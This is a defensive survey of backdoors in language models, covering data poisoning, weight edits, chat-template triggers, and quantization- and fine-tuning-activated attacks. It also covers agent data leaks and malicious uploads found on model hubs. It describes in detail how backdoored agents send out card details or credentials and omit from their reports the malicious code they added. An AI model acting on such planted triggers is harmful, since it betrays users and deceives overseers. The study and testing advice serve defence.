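Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. Poison written as normal prose is therefore more likely than gibberish to reach the model, though it may be harder for the model to learn from.

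### Poisoning a fine-tune

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, and an attack on it can succeed with far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that this made little difference. They fitted a formula to the results:

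$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. As $\beta$ grows, the exponent approaches zero and the success rate approaches 86%. According to this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the precise numbers matter less than how little they change. This payload is harmful, so the objection about gibberish has less force for fine-tuning.

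The learning rate and the order of the data mattered more than the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. When they raised the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. In the Llama fine-tune, the backdoor mostly disappeared when all the poisoned examples came first and a long run of clean data followed.

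In July 2026 Digital Trends, drawing on a report in The Register, described a demonstration that used even fewer poisoned examples. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, first fine-tuned an open-weight model to change its JavaScript coding conventions even when a user told it not to. She then tried to make it write insecure code, and after ten poisoned examples it reliably produced code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and she found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

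Ten examples could plausibly be enough, given how much the learning rate changed the results for GPT-3.5-turbo. But the published account is much weaker evidence than a controlled study. Digital Trends doesn't name the model or say how many tests support the word "reliably". It mentions no comparison with a model fine-tuned on clean examples, which matters because language models sometimes write insecure code without any poisoning. It also doesn't say whether the flaw appeared only after a trigger or in all the model's code, where a reviewer would find it more easily. The demonstration is good evidence that one person with a small budget can poison a model, but it doesn't establish ten examples as a threshold.

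The exact number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust a stranger's fine-tune, because the uploader can include as many as they like. A low number matters more to an organisation that fine-tunes a model on data from many contributors, because one dishonest contributor could supply a few dozen examples without standing out.

### What can set off a backdoor

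Most of these experiments used a fixed phrase or string as the trigger, mainly because it is easy to insert and count. A tester who guesses at such strings can sometimes activate a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. Souly and colleagues tested their German backdoor with phrases that resembled the trigger and found that a newly poisoned model sometimes responded to them. After more training on clean data, it responded much more selectively. Guessing at partial triggers may therefore work less well on a backdoor planted early in pretraining than on one from a recent fine-tune.

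The file paths that Hu and colleagues used as triggers are harder to find by guessing strings because they look ordinary. Paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents set off the backdoor almost as often as paths that did, because the model had learned to react to the company's name wherever it occurred in a path. A standard set of test prompts is unlikely to contain the name of the organisation running the test, so testers should include their organisation's own names, directories and products in realistic tasks.

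A topic can act much like a trigger. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which about 100 poisoned examples made a model respond negatively to a chosen word or phrase. Each answer may look fine on its own, so a tester has to ask the same question about many people, companies or countries and compare the answers. Zhang and colleagues planted product preferences, which a tester would likewise notice only by asking about those products.

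A model with a backdoor triggered by a date can pass every test before deployment and behave differently later. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier backdoors of this kind, including one in the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments that depended on the year stated in the prompt. A language model has no clock and has to infer the date from what it reads, so testers can repeat their tests with later dates in the prompt. Other researchers have used references to events after training as the trigger, so the prompts should also include recent news.

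If the trigger is a writing style, test prompts written by one team in one style would probably miss it. Imu and colleagues also cite backdoors triggered by requests for answers of a particular length or in a particular language, which ordinary users often make.

In models that process speech, the trigger can be a person's voice. *You Are the Trigger* describes speech-recognition models that transcribe everyone normally except one target, whose words they replace with the attacker's. The main experiments targeted the actor Judi Dench, using two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech. On new recordings of her voice, the backdoor worked 90.2% of the time in one model and 97.0% in another, and it affected at most 1.7% of other speakers' recordings. A test with volunteers' voices would miss it, so testers need recordings of the people an attacker might target, such as the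 organisation's executives. In the first model, the attack also raised the error rate on one set of clean recordings from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a comparison with the original model would have shown.

Imu and colleagues built a backdoor that degrades a model's reasoning in stages over a conversation. At first the model reasons correctly. As more trigger words appear, it begins to skip necessary steps, then makes errors but still gives the right answer, and finally gives wrong answers. A tester who starts a new conversation for each question, or who checks only final answers, could miss the earlier stages. The attack depends on a separate program that runs alongside the model, counts the trigger words and adds a hidden token to each prompt to select the stage. A deployer who runs the weights with their own software would leave that program out. Comparing the tokenizer with the original would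 also reveal four extra tokens.

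## Experiments with tampering after training

An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the training data by downloading a finished model, changing its weights or chat template, and uploading the result under a new name. The upload would not look odd, because modified copies are common on public hubs. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Their weights all differ from the originals, so a user can't tell from a difference alone whether a model also has a backdoor.

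### Retraining a finished model

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a 2025 demonstration based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which processes the previous layer's output. The author changed only the first layer, so the other layers kept their original weights but processed its altered output. The author also plotted the difference between a normal model's weights and a backdoored one's, to show that this difference did not reveal what the backdoor did.

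Mada ran a similar experiment in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, backdooring five open-weight models with different architectures, using one LoRA adapter for each. The models inserted malicious code only when working on files from the Linux kernel. Kernel developers would supply this trigger in their daily work, much as employees would type the company name in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

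Both experiments rely on someone accepting and running the model's code. A coding agent can do damage sooner because it reads files and runs commands itself. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented GPU. The researchers then ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. When the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials. A post by slabb, *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, says the attack cost under $50 and the model behaved normally on every other request.

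The ProjectDiscovery demonstration shows that the attack takes few resources and works in a widely used agent that nobody has tampered with. One demonstration can't establish the researchers' claim that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor, which is their opinion of the tools companies use. A log of the agent's commands and outgoing connections might well show the theft, though perhaps only afterwards.

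### Editing a few thousand weights

Fine-tuning normally makes small changes to many weights. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to change as few as possible. His program starts with a trigger and the text the model should produce in response. At each step, it calculates which row of which weight matrix most influences the probability of that text and shifts that row slightly.

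The best result came from Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters. After 300 steps, which took five and a half minutes, the trigger made it print a short marker. The edited model differed from the original in roughly 5,600 parameters, or about 0.0002% of the total.

Tanveer compared the two copies on eight ordinary prompts, and they agreed on the most likely next token at every position he checked. Their KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more, averaged 0.000015. Two GPT-2 models that he fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds had a divergence of 0.0566, about 3,770 times as large. That comparison involves a different model, and eight prompts are very few, but an ordinary test would be unlikely to detect the edit.

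The method worked much less well on the other models. Tanveer tried it on 18 models with 124 million to 31 billion parameters, though some runs were incomplete. Eight models printed the marker with the standard step size and the first trigger he tried. Two more did so with larger steps and one with different triggers. No run succeeded on the remaining seven. He measured side effects in six edited models, and only Phi-2 stayed within his limit. Phi-4-mini printed the marker, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 33 to about 10,900, so any user would have seen that it was broken.

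Tool calls, a more useful payload, were harder to install. Tanveer tried to make ten models write a tool call, and three produced the full text. Phi-2 had not done so after 10,000 steps. Even a correctly written tool call does nothing unless the agent software accepts and executes it.

A deployer who has a clean copy of the model can easily detect these edits by comparing the weights. The size of the change in one of Phi-2's edited rows was 226 standard deviations above the average for its matrix. Tanveer tried to make the edits harder to detect, for example by spreading them over more rows, but none of the nine attempts he completed produced the target text. So far, his method can hide a backdoor from a behavioural test but not from this comparison.

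Some newer models have a built-in memory for recalling what they learned in training, which gives an attacker another part to edit. Help Net Security describes BadEngram, an attack on this memory by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe. In a controlled experiment, the attack changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters, a hundred times the share Tanveer changed in Phi-2.

### Hidden instructions in the chat template

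The template attack by Fogel and colleagues leaves the weights alone. They define the altered template $T'$ like this:

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \text{prepend}(\pi,\, T(m)) & \text{if the user's latest message contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the conversation, $T$ is the original template, $\tau$ is the trigger phrase and $\pi$ is the hidden instruction. The instruction goes before the deployer's system prompt, in the position models give the most authority.

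Without the trigger, both templates produce identical text, so the model cannot behave differently. But the whole attack is written in the template, where anyone who opens the file can read it.

*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a variant for models that sort text into categories. The template adds the attacker's instruction to the system prompt and relies on the model to follow it. The attack is easier to discover if the instruction is present in every conversation, because a deployer who prints the finished prompt will see it.

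Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* reports that the company first demonstrated a template backdoor on a single model. It then worked with Fujitsu on the larger study by Fogel and colleagues, which covered 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested each model with the clean and altered templates, both with and without the trigger, which let them check whether the trigger phrase affected the model by itself.

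In the first test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. The trigger was "please answer precisely", which a user might easily write. Each model answered 500 questions in each condition, about 36,000 answers in total. The table shows average accuracy for each family.

| Model family | Clean template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
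| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| Average | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The trigger phrase alone and the altered template alone changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were believable. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to become, the model with the backdoor active answered "a doctor". The correct answer is "a priest".

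In the second test, the trigger was a request for references and the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models included the address in about 90% of attempts when it was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when they had to encode it. They never produced it in the other three conditions.

The software that runs the model made little difference. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three models on four common inference engines, and success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is expected, because every engine runs the template before the model receives any text.

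All of this depends on the model following the hidden instruction. Models that were better at following instructions tended to be more vulnerable, although the study doesn't establish that one causes the other. So deployers can't assume that a more capable model is less vulnerable.

The researchers also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, whose security scans raised no warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, so they miss a template that only adds text to a prompt. Düzgün later found real malicious templates on the site (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

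A deployer can compare the downloaded template with the original developer's, line by line. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but they warn that organisations often customise templates for good reasons, so a platform that flagged every difference would raise many false alarms. This is less of a problem for a deployer checking one model, who can read each difference or use the developer's own template.

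### Template backdoors in agents

Fogel and colleagues tried the attack on two popular open-source agents without changing the agents' code. The first was Browser Use, which operates a web browser. They gave it an altered copy of Qwen3-14B and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The template checked the latest message for the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appeared when the agent reached the checkout page, so the user never had to type a trigger. The hidden instruction then made the agent send the buyer's name, email, address and card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase as usual.

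The other agent was OpenHands, which writes software. The trigger was a developer's request to "make it production ready". The agent did the work and described it accurately, except that it didn't mention adding a line to the web page that loaded a script from the attacker's server. The script stole login data when someone opened the finished application, even if that person had never used the model. The stolen data included a token that gave access to the developer's own workspace.

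These demonstrations were small. The card details leaked in all four shopping trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. Four successes in four attempts give a 95% lower confidence bound of about 47% on the true success rate, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05.

Two standard sets of agent tasks provide better estimates. On AgentDojo, the backdoor achieved the attacker's goal in 60.9% of triggered tasks with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. In most of the cases where the backdoor failed with Qwen3-8B, the model's reasoning either covered only the user's task or reached the token limit before it finished. The researchers see this as a side effect of the model's long reasoning rather than a safety feature. Without the trigger, the success rate never exceeded 0.8%.

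Most defences against prompt injection did little to stop an instruction in the template. Marking outside text with delimiters, a defence from AgentDojo, had no measurable effect. On Agent Security Bench, the backdoor succeeded in 83.0% of tasks with Mistral-8B, and two of the three defences tested reduced that only to 78.7% and 82.0%.

The third defence, a warning in the prompt, cut the rate to 36.2%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks. For this reason, the paper says the backdoor bypassed every defence. That is a reasonable judgement about whether the defence is usable, but it does not mean the warning had no effect.

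### Backdoors that wait for quantization or fine-tuning

An attacker can also design a backdoor that stays inactive until the user changes the model. Egashira and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, showed how to do this with quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. In a simple version, with a step of size $s$ between the allowed values, a weight $w$ becomes

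$$q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s).$$

If $s$ is 0.01, every weight between 0.115 and 0.125 becomes 0.12, so many different full-precision models become the same quantized model. The attacker starts with a malicious model and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. They then train the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. A tester who examines the full-precision version sees a well-behaved model, but rounding turns it back into the malicious one. Coarser rounding widens the ranges, which lets the attacker change the weights more.

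Rounding can also disable a backdoor. Tanveer had three edited models that reliably printed their marker, but none printed it in full after he rounded the weights to 8-bit precision. He simulated the rounding and didn't use the methods that produce real GGUF files, so this isn't evidence that quantizing a model makes it safe. It does show that results from testing one version may not apply to another. A file's name is also an unreliable guide to its precision, since one of his exported files was named after the 8-bit test but stored its weights at 16 and 32 bits.

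Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor too. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) trained a model while simulating the fine-tuning a later user might do, and rewarded it for behaving normally before that step and maliciously after it. The user's own fine-tuning then activates the malicious behaviour, even though the user's data is clean. In some of the poisoning experiments, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor instead, so a deployer can't know in advance which effect to expect.

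An organisation therefore has to test the exact copy of the model it will deploy. If it plans to run a 4-bit GGUF file, it should test that file with the same chat template and inference software. Tanveer found that changes in the software could also affect whether a trigger worked. If the organisation later quantizes or fine-tunes the model, it needs to test again because the earlier results no longer apply.

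A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can confirm that two copies of a file are the same, but not that they are safe. Tanveer points out that a hash supplied with a malicious file will match that file. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to establish where a model came from, preferably through a digital signature from the publisher, before testing its behaviour. Their paper says that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A signature proves who published the file, but the deployer still has to decide whether to trust that publisher.

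### Agents that leak what they remember

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) put a data-stealing backdoor in the weights of an agent's model. The attacker fine-tunes a model for a particular profession or hobby and publishes it as a specialist assistant. Many agents keep a memory of user details such as names, locations and past conversations. When the trigger appears, the model looks up these details and sends them to the attacker's server, disguised as an ordinary search request. It also answers the user's question, so the conversation seems normal.

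Each trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary words. A model for livestreamers might react when a question mentions both the recording program OBS and the site Twitch, and one for students might react to "gradient" and "homework". The words can appear anywhere in the question. Zhang and Pei trained the models on 2,500 examples for each combination, mixed with similar questions that lacked the trigger.

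Testers who ask realistic questions in the model's specialty would probably activate this backdoor by accident, but they could miss it if they read only the answers, which are meant to be helpful. To detect it, they need to put invented personal details in the agent's memory and check every tool call for them. A model tested as a plain chatbot, without tools, has no personal details to steal and no way to send them.

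The server can also try to get information that isn't yet in the agent's memory. It replies to the disguised search with text that is relevant to the question but also guides the conversation. A filter might catch a direct request for the user's location, so the server instead replies that network performance varies by provider and region. The backdoored model then asks the user about both. The reply can also include trigger words, which the model repeats, so the backdoor stays active even if the user changes the subject.

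This attack works only if the agent has access to personal data and can send requests to any address. Zhang and Pei argue that this combination is common in self-hosted agents and acknowledge that strict lists of permitted connections reduce the risk. Such a list protects against this kind of theft even if nobody finds the trigger.

### Making a model more obedient to planted text

The replies from the attacker's server are a form of indirect prompt injection. Zhang and Pei designed them so that only the backdoored model would recognise the cues as instructions. A clean model could read the same page and treat it as ordinary information, and a filter that looks for explicit commands would find none.

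An attacker can also weaken a model's general resistance to prompt injection. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Making LLMs Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Poisoning Alignment*, poisoned the data used to teach a model which answers people prefer. In each poisoned example, the prompt contains a legitimate task and a planted instruction, and the answer marked as preferred follows the planted instruction. They found that poisoning a small share of this data made models substantially more vulnerable to prompt injection but left their general abilities about the same.

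This is data poisoning without a secret trigger. Anyone who can get text into the model's input can exploit it, including attackers who had no part in the poisoning. A search for hidden triggers would find nothing, and neither would a test of general ability. The change would appear in an injection test, but even clean models follow some planted instructions, so a high score alone wouldn't prove tampering. The deployer would have to run the same test on the original model and compare the results.

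## What has been found on public model hubs

Most of the attacks described so far were experiments. Searches of public hubs have also found real attacks, in which attackers hid ordinary malware in a model download or altered the model's chat template. These searches weren't designed to find backdoors in the weights.

### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün, a security researcher who runs the Malspark project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them and looked for extra data after the weights in GGUF files. Düzgün found five malicious repositories from two accounts. The repositories had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

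The first account, Mir2k, uploaded two "uncensored" models with a trojan attached to the end of each file, a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Software that runs GGUF files reads only the parts listed in the header, so it ignored the extra data and the models worked normally. The trojan was harmless until someone started it. To get users to do that, the template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command-line program. Running the command unpacked and launched the trojan, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

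Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on the 26th. The two models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, but the earlier downloads contained the trojan without the instruction to run it. Nobody has reported how many people got both.

The second account, timdedid, uploaded three identical copies of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their template contained a backdoor of the kind Fogel and colleagues tested. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. The trigger is so common that almost any tester would set it off within a few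 questions, but a tester using the model as a plain chatbot would never see the script run.

The more than 2,400 "victims" in Düzgün's headline are Hugging Face downloads. One person may account for several of these, and a download does not necessarily mean an infection. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that an independent check the day after the scan's publication found 2,807 downloads. Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories, but this does not remove copies hosted elsewhere. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the timdedid files still available from Ollama, a program for running models locally that has its own library. The copy's hash matched that of the malicious file.

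### How common malicious models are

Five malicious repositories out of 3,273,389 is about 1.5 per million. This understates the risk for someone choosing a GGUF model, because most repositories contain no GGUF files. Faisal reports that 226,310 do, which makes the rate about 22 per million.

The rate is higher still among models with their refusals removed, which all five of the attackers' repositories claimed to offer. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could ...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic".

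| Group | Size | Malicious repositories per million |
|---|---|---|
| All public repositories | 3,273,389 | 1.5 |
| GGUF repositories | 226,310 | 22 |
| Models tagged as uncensored or similar | about 6,500 | about 770 |

The last row is a rough estimate because the count comes from four months before the scan and the tags may miss some models. It still suggests that someone who picks an uncensored model at random faces a risk closer to one in a thousand than one in a million. But people don't pick at random, and Mir2k also created 12 empty repositories named after models that users were expecting, presumably to appear in searches when those models came out.

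All of these rates are minimums. The scan examined templates and checked for trailing data, so a model with a backdoor in its weights, such as the BadSeek demonstration, would have passed. It also did not check for malware in the Python scripts that some repositories include.

The scan also covered only one day. All five repositories were less than a week old, which could mean these attacks had just begun or that the hub usually removes such files quickly. If malicious repositories stayed online for a week on average (an invented figure), finding five on any given day would imply about 260 new ones a year.

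False alarms are a far bigger problem at rates this low than in the earlier example of 20 backdoored models among 1,000. A tool that caught all five malicious repositories and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean GGUF ones would raise about 2,260 false alarms, or about 450 for every malicious repository. Düzgün's scan avoided this problem because a hidden instruction in a template is readable text that a person can check in a minute, while a suspicious pattern in the weights is much harder to confirm.

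### Other surveys of templates

A similar search ten months earlier had found no poisoned templates. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a January 2026 study for the software company Splunk, examined templates from about 156,000 GGUF models. Removing duplicates left roughly 50 distinct templates worth reading. Some differed from the template shown on the repository's page, but only in style or to adapt the model to other software. He concluded that template poisoning was plausible but "currently unexploited".

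The evidence that attackers started using templates between January and November is weak. At 22 per million, Hodgkinson's collection should have held about 3.5 malicious repositories, and the chance of finding none would be about 3%. But that calculation treats the five as independent, and only two people or groups uploaded them. Counting each account once lowers the expected number to 1.4 and raises the chance of finding none to 25%. Hodgkinson also downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, so he could not have seen a program attached to the end.

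*Canary*, an undated audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, reports a much higher rate of about 130 dangerous templates per million models (24 in total). Twenty of them tried to run commands on the user's computer through a flaw in certain loading software. Düzgün points out that such templates fail in the restricted engines that most local programs use. The other four changed what the model wrote. One inserted a link into the conversation and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions.

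That template was in a repository with "test" in its name and may have been an experiment. The audit reports no false positives, but it also describes its results as prompts for review, not proof that a model is malicious. It therefore seems to count any template capable of harm, whatever its author intended. Nobody has independently checked the 24. Four templates that change a model's output would be about 22 per million, the same as Düzgün's rate, but with counts this small the match is probably a coincidence.

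### Malware that poses as a model

The incidents with the most downloads did not depend on a language model. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI release. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the attacker copied the original documentation almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The script printed fake training output while it fetched a program that stole passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The script got its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository.

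The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated the download count. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. Popularity on a hub is evidently easy to fake, so it is a poor reason to trust an upload.

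In autumn 2026 another company, Pluto Security, found 31 malicious repositories across seven accounts. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reports that they posed as small test versions of Qwen2, an Alibaba model. The attacker was targeting servers with powerful graphics cards. If the owner had turned on the option to trust remote code, the repository's Python script ran before any model loaded. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the victim's machine. The most popular repository contained no model and had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 new repositories appeared within days.

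There is evidence that this attack had victims. Pluto Security saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. That is little for 28,412 downloads, which suggests that few of them led to a lasting infection.

Some attackers abuse model hubs without offering a model. In late November 2026 the security company JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face demo pages advertising video game cheats, along with at least 201 model repositories that were empty or held fake pages. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* explains that the pages sent visitors to another site, which tricked them into installing password-stealing malware. Counting those 201 repositories as malicious models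 would give a rate 40 times Düzgün's, so headline figures for "malicious AI models" are hard to interpret without knowing what was counted.

For a deployer, the important distinction is between malware in the package and a backdoor in the model.

| Incident | What carried the attack | Effect on a model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k, November 2026 | Program at the end of the file, plus chat template | A command at the start of every answer |
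| timdedid, November 2026 | Chat template | Attempts to run a script after "What is" |
| Fake Qwen2 repositories, autumn 2026 | Python loading code | None |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Script that users were told to run | None |

Malware attacks the computer when someone loads or runs a file, regardless of what the model writes. Conversation tests don't detect it, and the damage may be done before a tester types the first question. Security software can look for it, and a locked-down machine with no network access limits what it can do. A backdoor acts through the model's output, so it stays dangerous on a machine that is free of malware. Only the timdedid templates contained a backdoor in the usual sense, because Mir2k's had no trigger. Mir2k used the model to deliver ordinary malware, and any user could see the strange line.

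### Safe and unsafe file formats

Much of the earlier malware on hubs used pickle, the storage format that can run commands while a file loads. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a search by JFrog that flagged around 100 models. Of these, 95% were built with PyTorch, a machine-learning library that traditionally saves models as pickles. About 20% of the flagged models opened a reverse shell. JFrog acknowledged that other security researchers might have uploaded some of them.

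The same doubt applies to two pickle models that the company ReversingLabs found in early 2025. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that they had apparently been on the site for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new technique, but both opened a reverse shell to a fixed address, which a harmless demonstration wouldn't need.

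Hugging Face's pickle scanner had missed both files. They used an unusual kind of compression, and their data was deliberately broken just after the malicious commands. Python runs a pickle's instructions in order, so the commands ran before it reached the broken data, whereas the scanner stopped with an error. heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* reports that the scanner also had a more basic weakness. It checked for a list of dangerous functions, and other researchers had found dangerous functions that weren't on it. Hugging Face improved the scanner's handling of broken files, but a scanner that relies on such a list can still miss dangerous functions that haven't been added to it.

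A year later, scanners were still missing simple cases. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake Qwen2 model that stayed online for three days in March 2026 and had 108 downloads. The entire model was a 10.2-kilobyte pickle that opened a reverse shell. No scanner had flagged it, although the file was obviously too small to hold a language model.

Safetensors removes this danger from the weights file because it stores only numbers. It also blocks the trick that Mir2k used, because the loader rejects any file that the listed tables of numbers don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't attach a program to the end. Loading a GGUF file doesn't normally run code, but the format allows extra data at the end. Large files may also escape antivirus checks, since Hugging Face scans only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick. Even at four bits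 per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes about 4.5 gigabytes.

Choosing safetensors protects only the weights file. The chat template comes with it and can carry the same hidden instructions as a template inside a GGUF file. The repository may also contain Python code, which is how attackers got into the servers attacked in autumn 2026. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats such code as a critical concern on other hubs too, including ModelScope and OpenCSG.

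For a time, turning off remote code did not close that route. In June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a model's configuration file run code even with the option switched off. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model load* (2026) reports that the ordinary loading command was enough to trigger it. SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) lists the affected versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. Neither article describes an attack that used the flaw. An organisation that had followed the official advice would still have been exposed the first time it opened a hostile model, which is a good reason to open new models on an isolated machine.

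### Backdoors in the weights

None of these incidents is a confirmed backdoor in the weights of a widely used release. This is only weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because none of the surveys examined weights. Investigators found the incidents through clear evidence, such as a hidden sentence, a stray program or a connection to a strange server. A backdoor in the weights leaves no evidence that clear. If it made a model write code with a security flaw, the developer would probably take the flaw for an ordinary mistake.

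Attackers may also have had little reason to put backdoors in model weights. A short script is enough to steal a password or hijack a graphics card, and either one can make money immediately. A backdoor in the weights suits someone who has a particular target and is willing to wait. There are fewer such attackers, though they are also harder to catch.

The best-known suspicion about a major release concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt contained words that the Chinese government considers politically sensitive, even though the words were irrelevant to the programming task. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the effect.

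CrowdStrike's researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 variations in context to make 6,050 prompts, and ran each one five times. Without the added context, 19% of the model's code had severe vulnerabilities. When the researchers added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike described as an increase of almost 50%. This is one of the most striking results from a large number of variations, and the extreme results in any such set are partly due to chance.

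The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. It often planned the whole program in its reasoning before declining to write it.

This resembles a backdoor, since particular words change the model's behaviour and the user isn't told, but CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that somebody had planted it. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model had come to associate the forbidden topics with negative behaviour in general. Other researchers have seen training spill over in this way. Models they trained to write insecure code also began to give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

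The size of the effect supports CrowdStrike's view. Many of the backdoors planted in the experiments described earlier worked most of the time. A developer with full control of training could surely cause more than eight extra flawed programs in a hundred. A saboteur would also want a specific flaw that they knew how to exploit, whereas a general decline in quality would produce various flaws that anyone might find.

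But a weak effect is also easier to deny, so an attacker who expected close scrutiny might prefer a backdoor that looks like carelessness. No measurement of the model's output can rule that out, though further tests could provide evidence either way. If the cause is a general aversion to certain topics, the model's essays and translations should get worse as well as its code. If only the code gets worse and the same exploitable flaw keeps appearing, that would look much more like sabotage. Certainty would probably require DeepSeek's training data, which the company hasn't published.

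A company that runs code the model writes is exposed either way. A general coding benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem, because its prompts rarely say who the code is for. As with other topic triggers, testers have to change the name in the prompt, keep the rest the same, and compare the rates of serious flaws. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 450 programs in each group.

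## Tests of methods for detecting a backdoor

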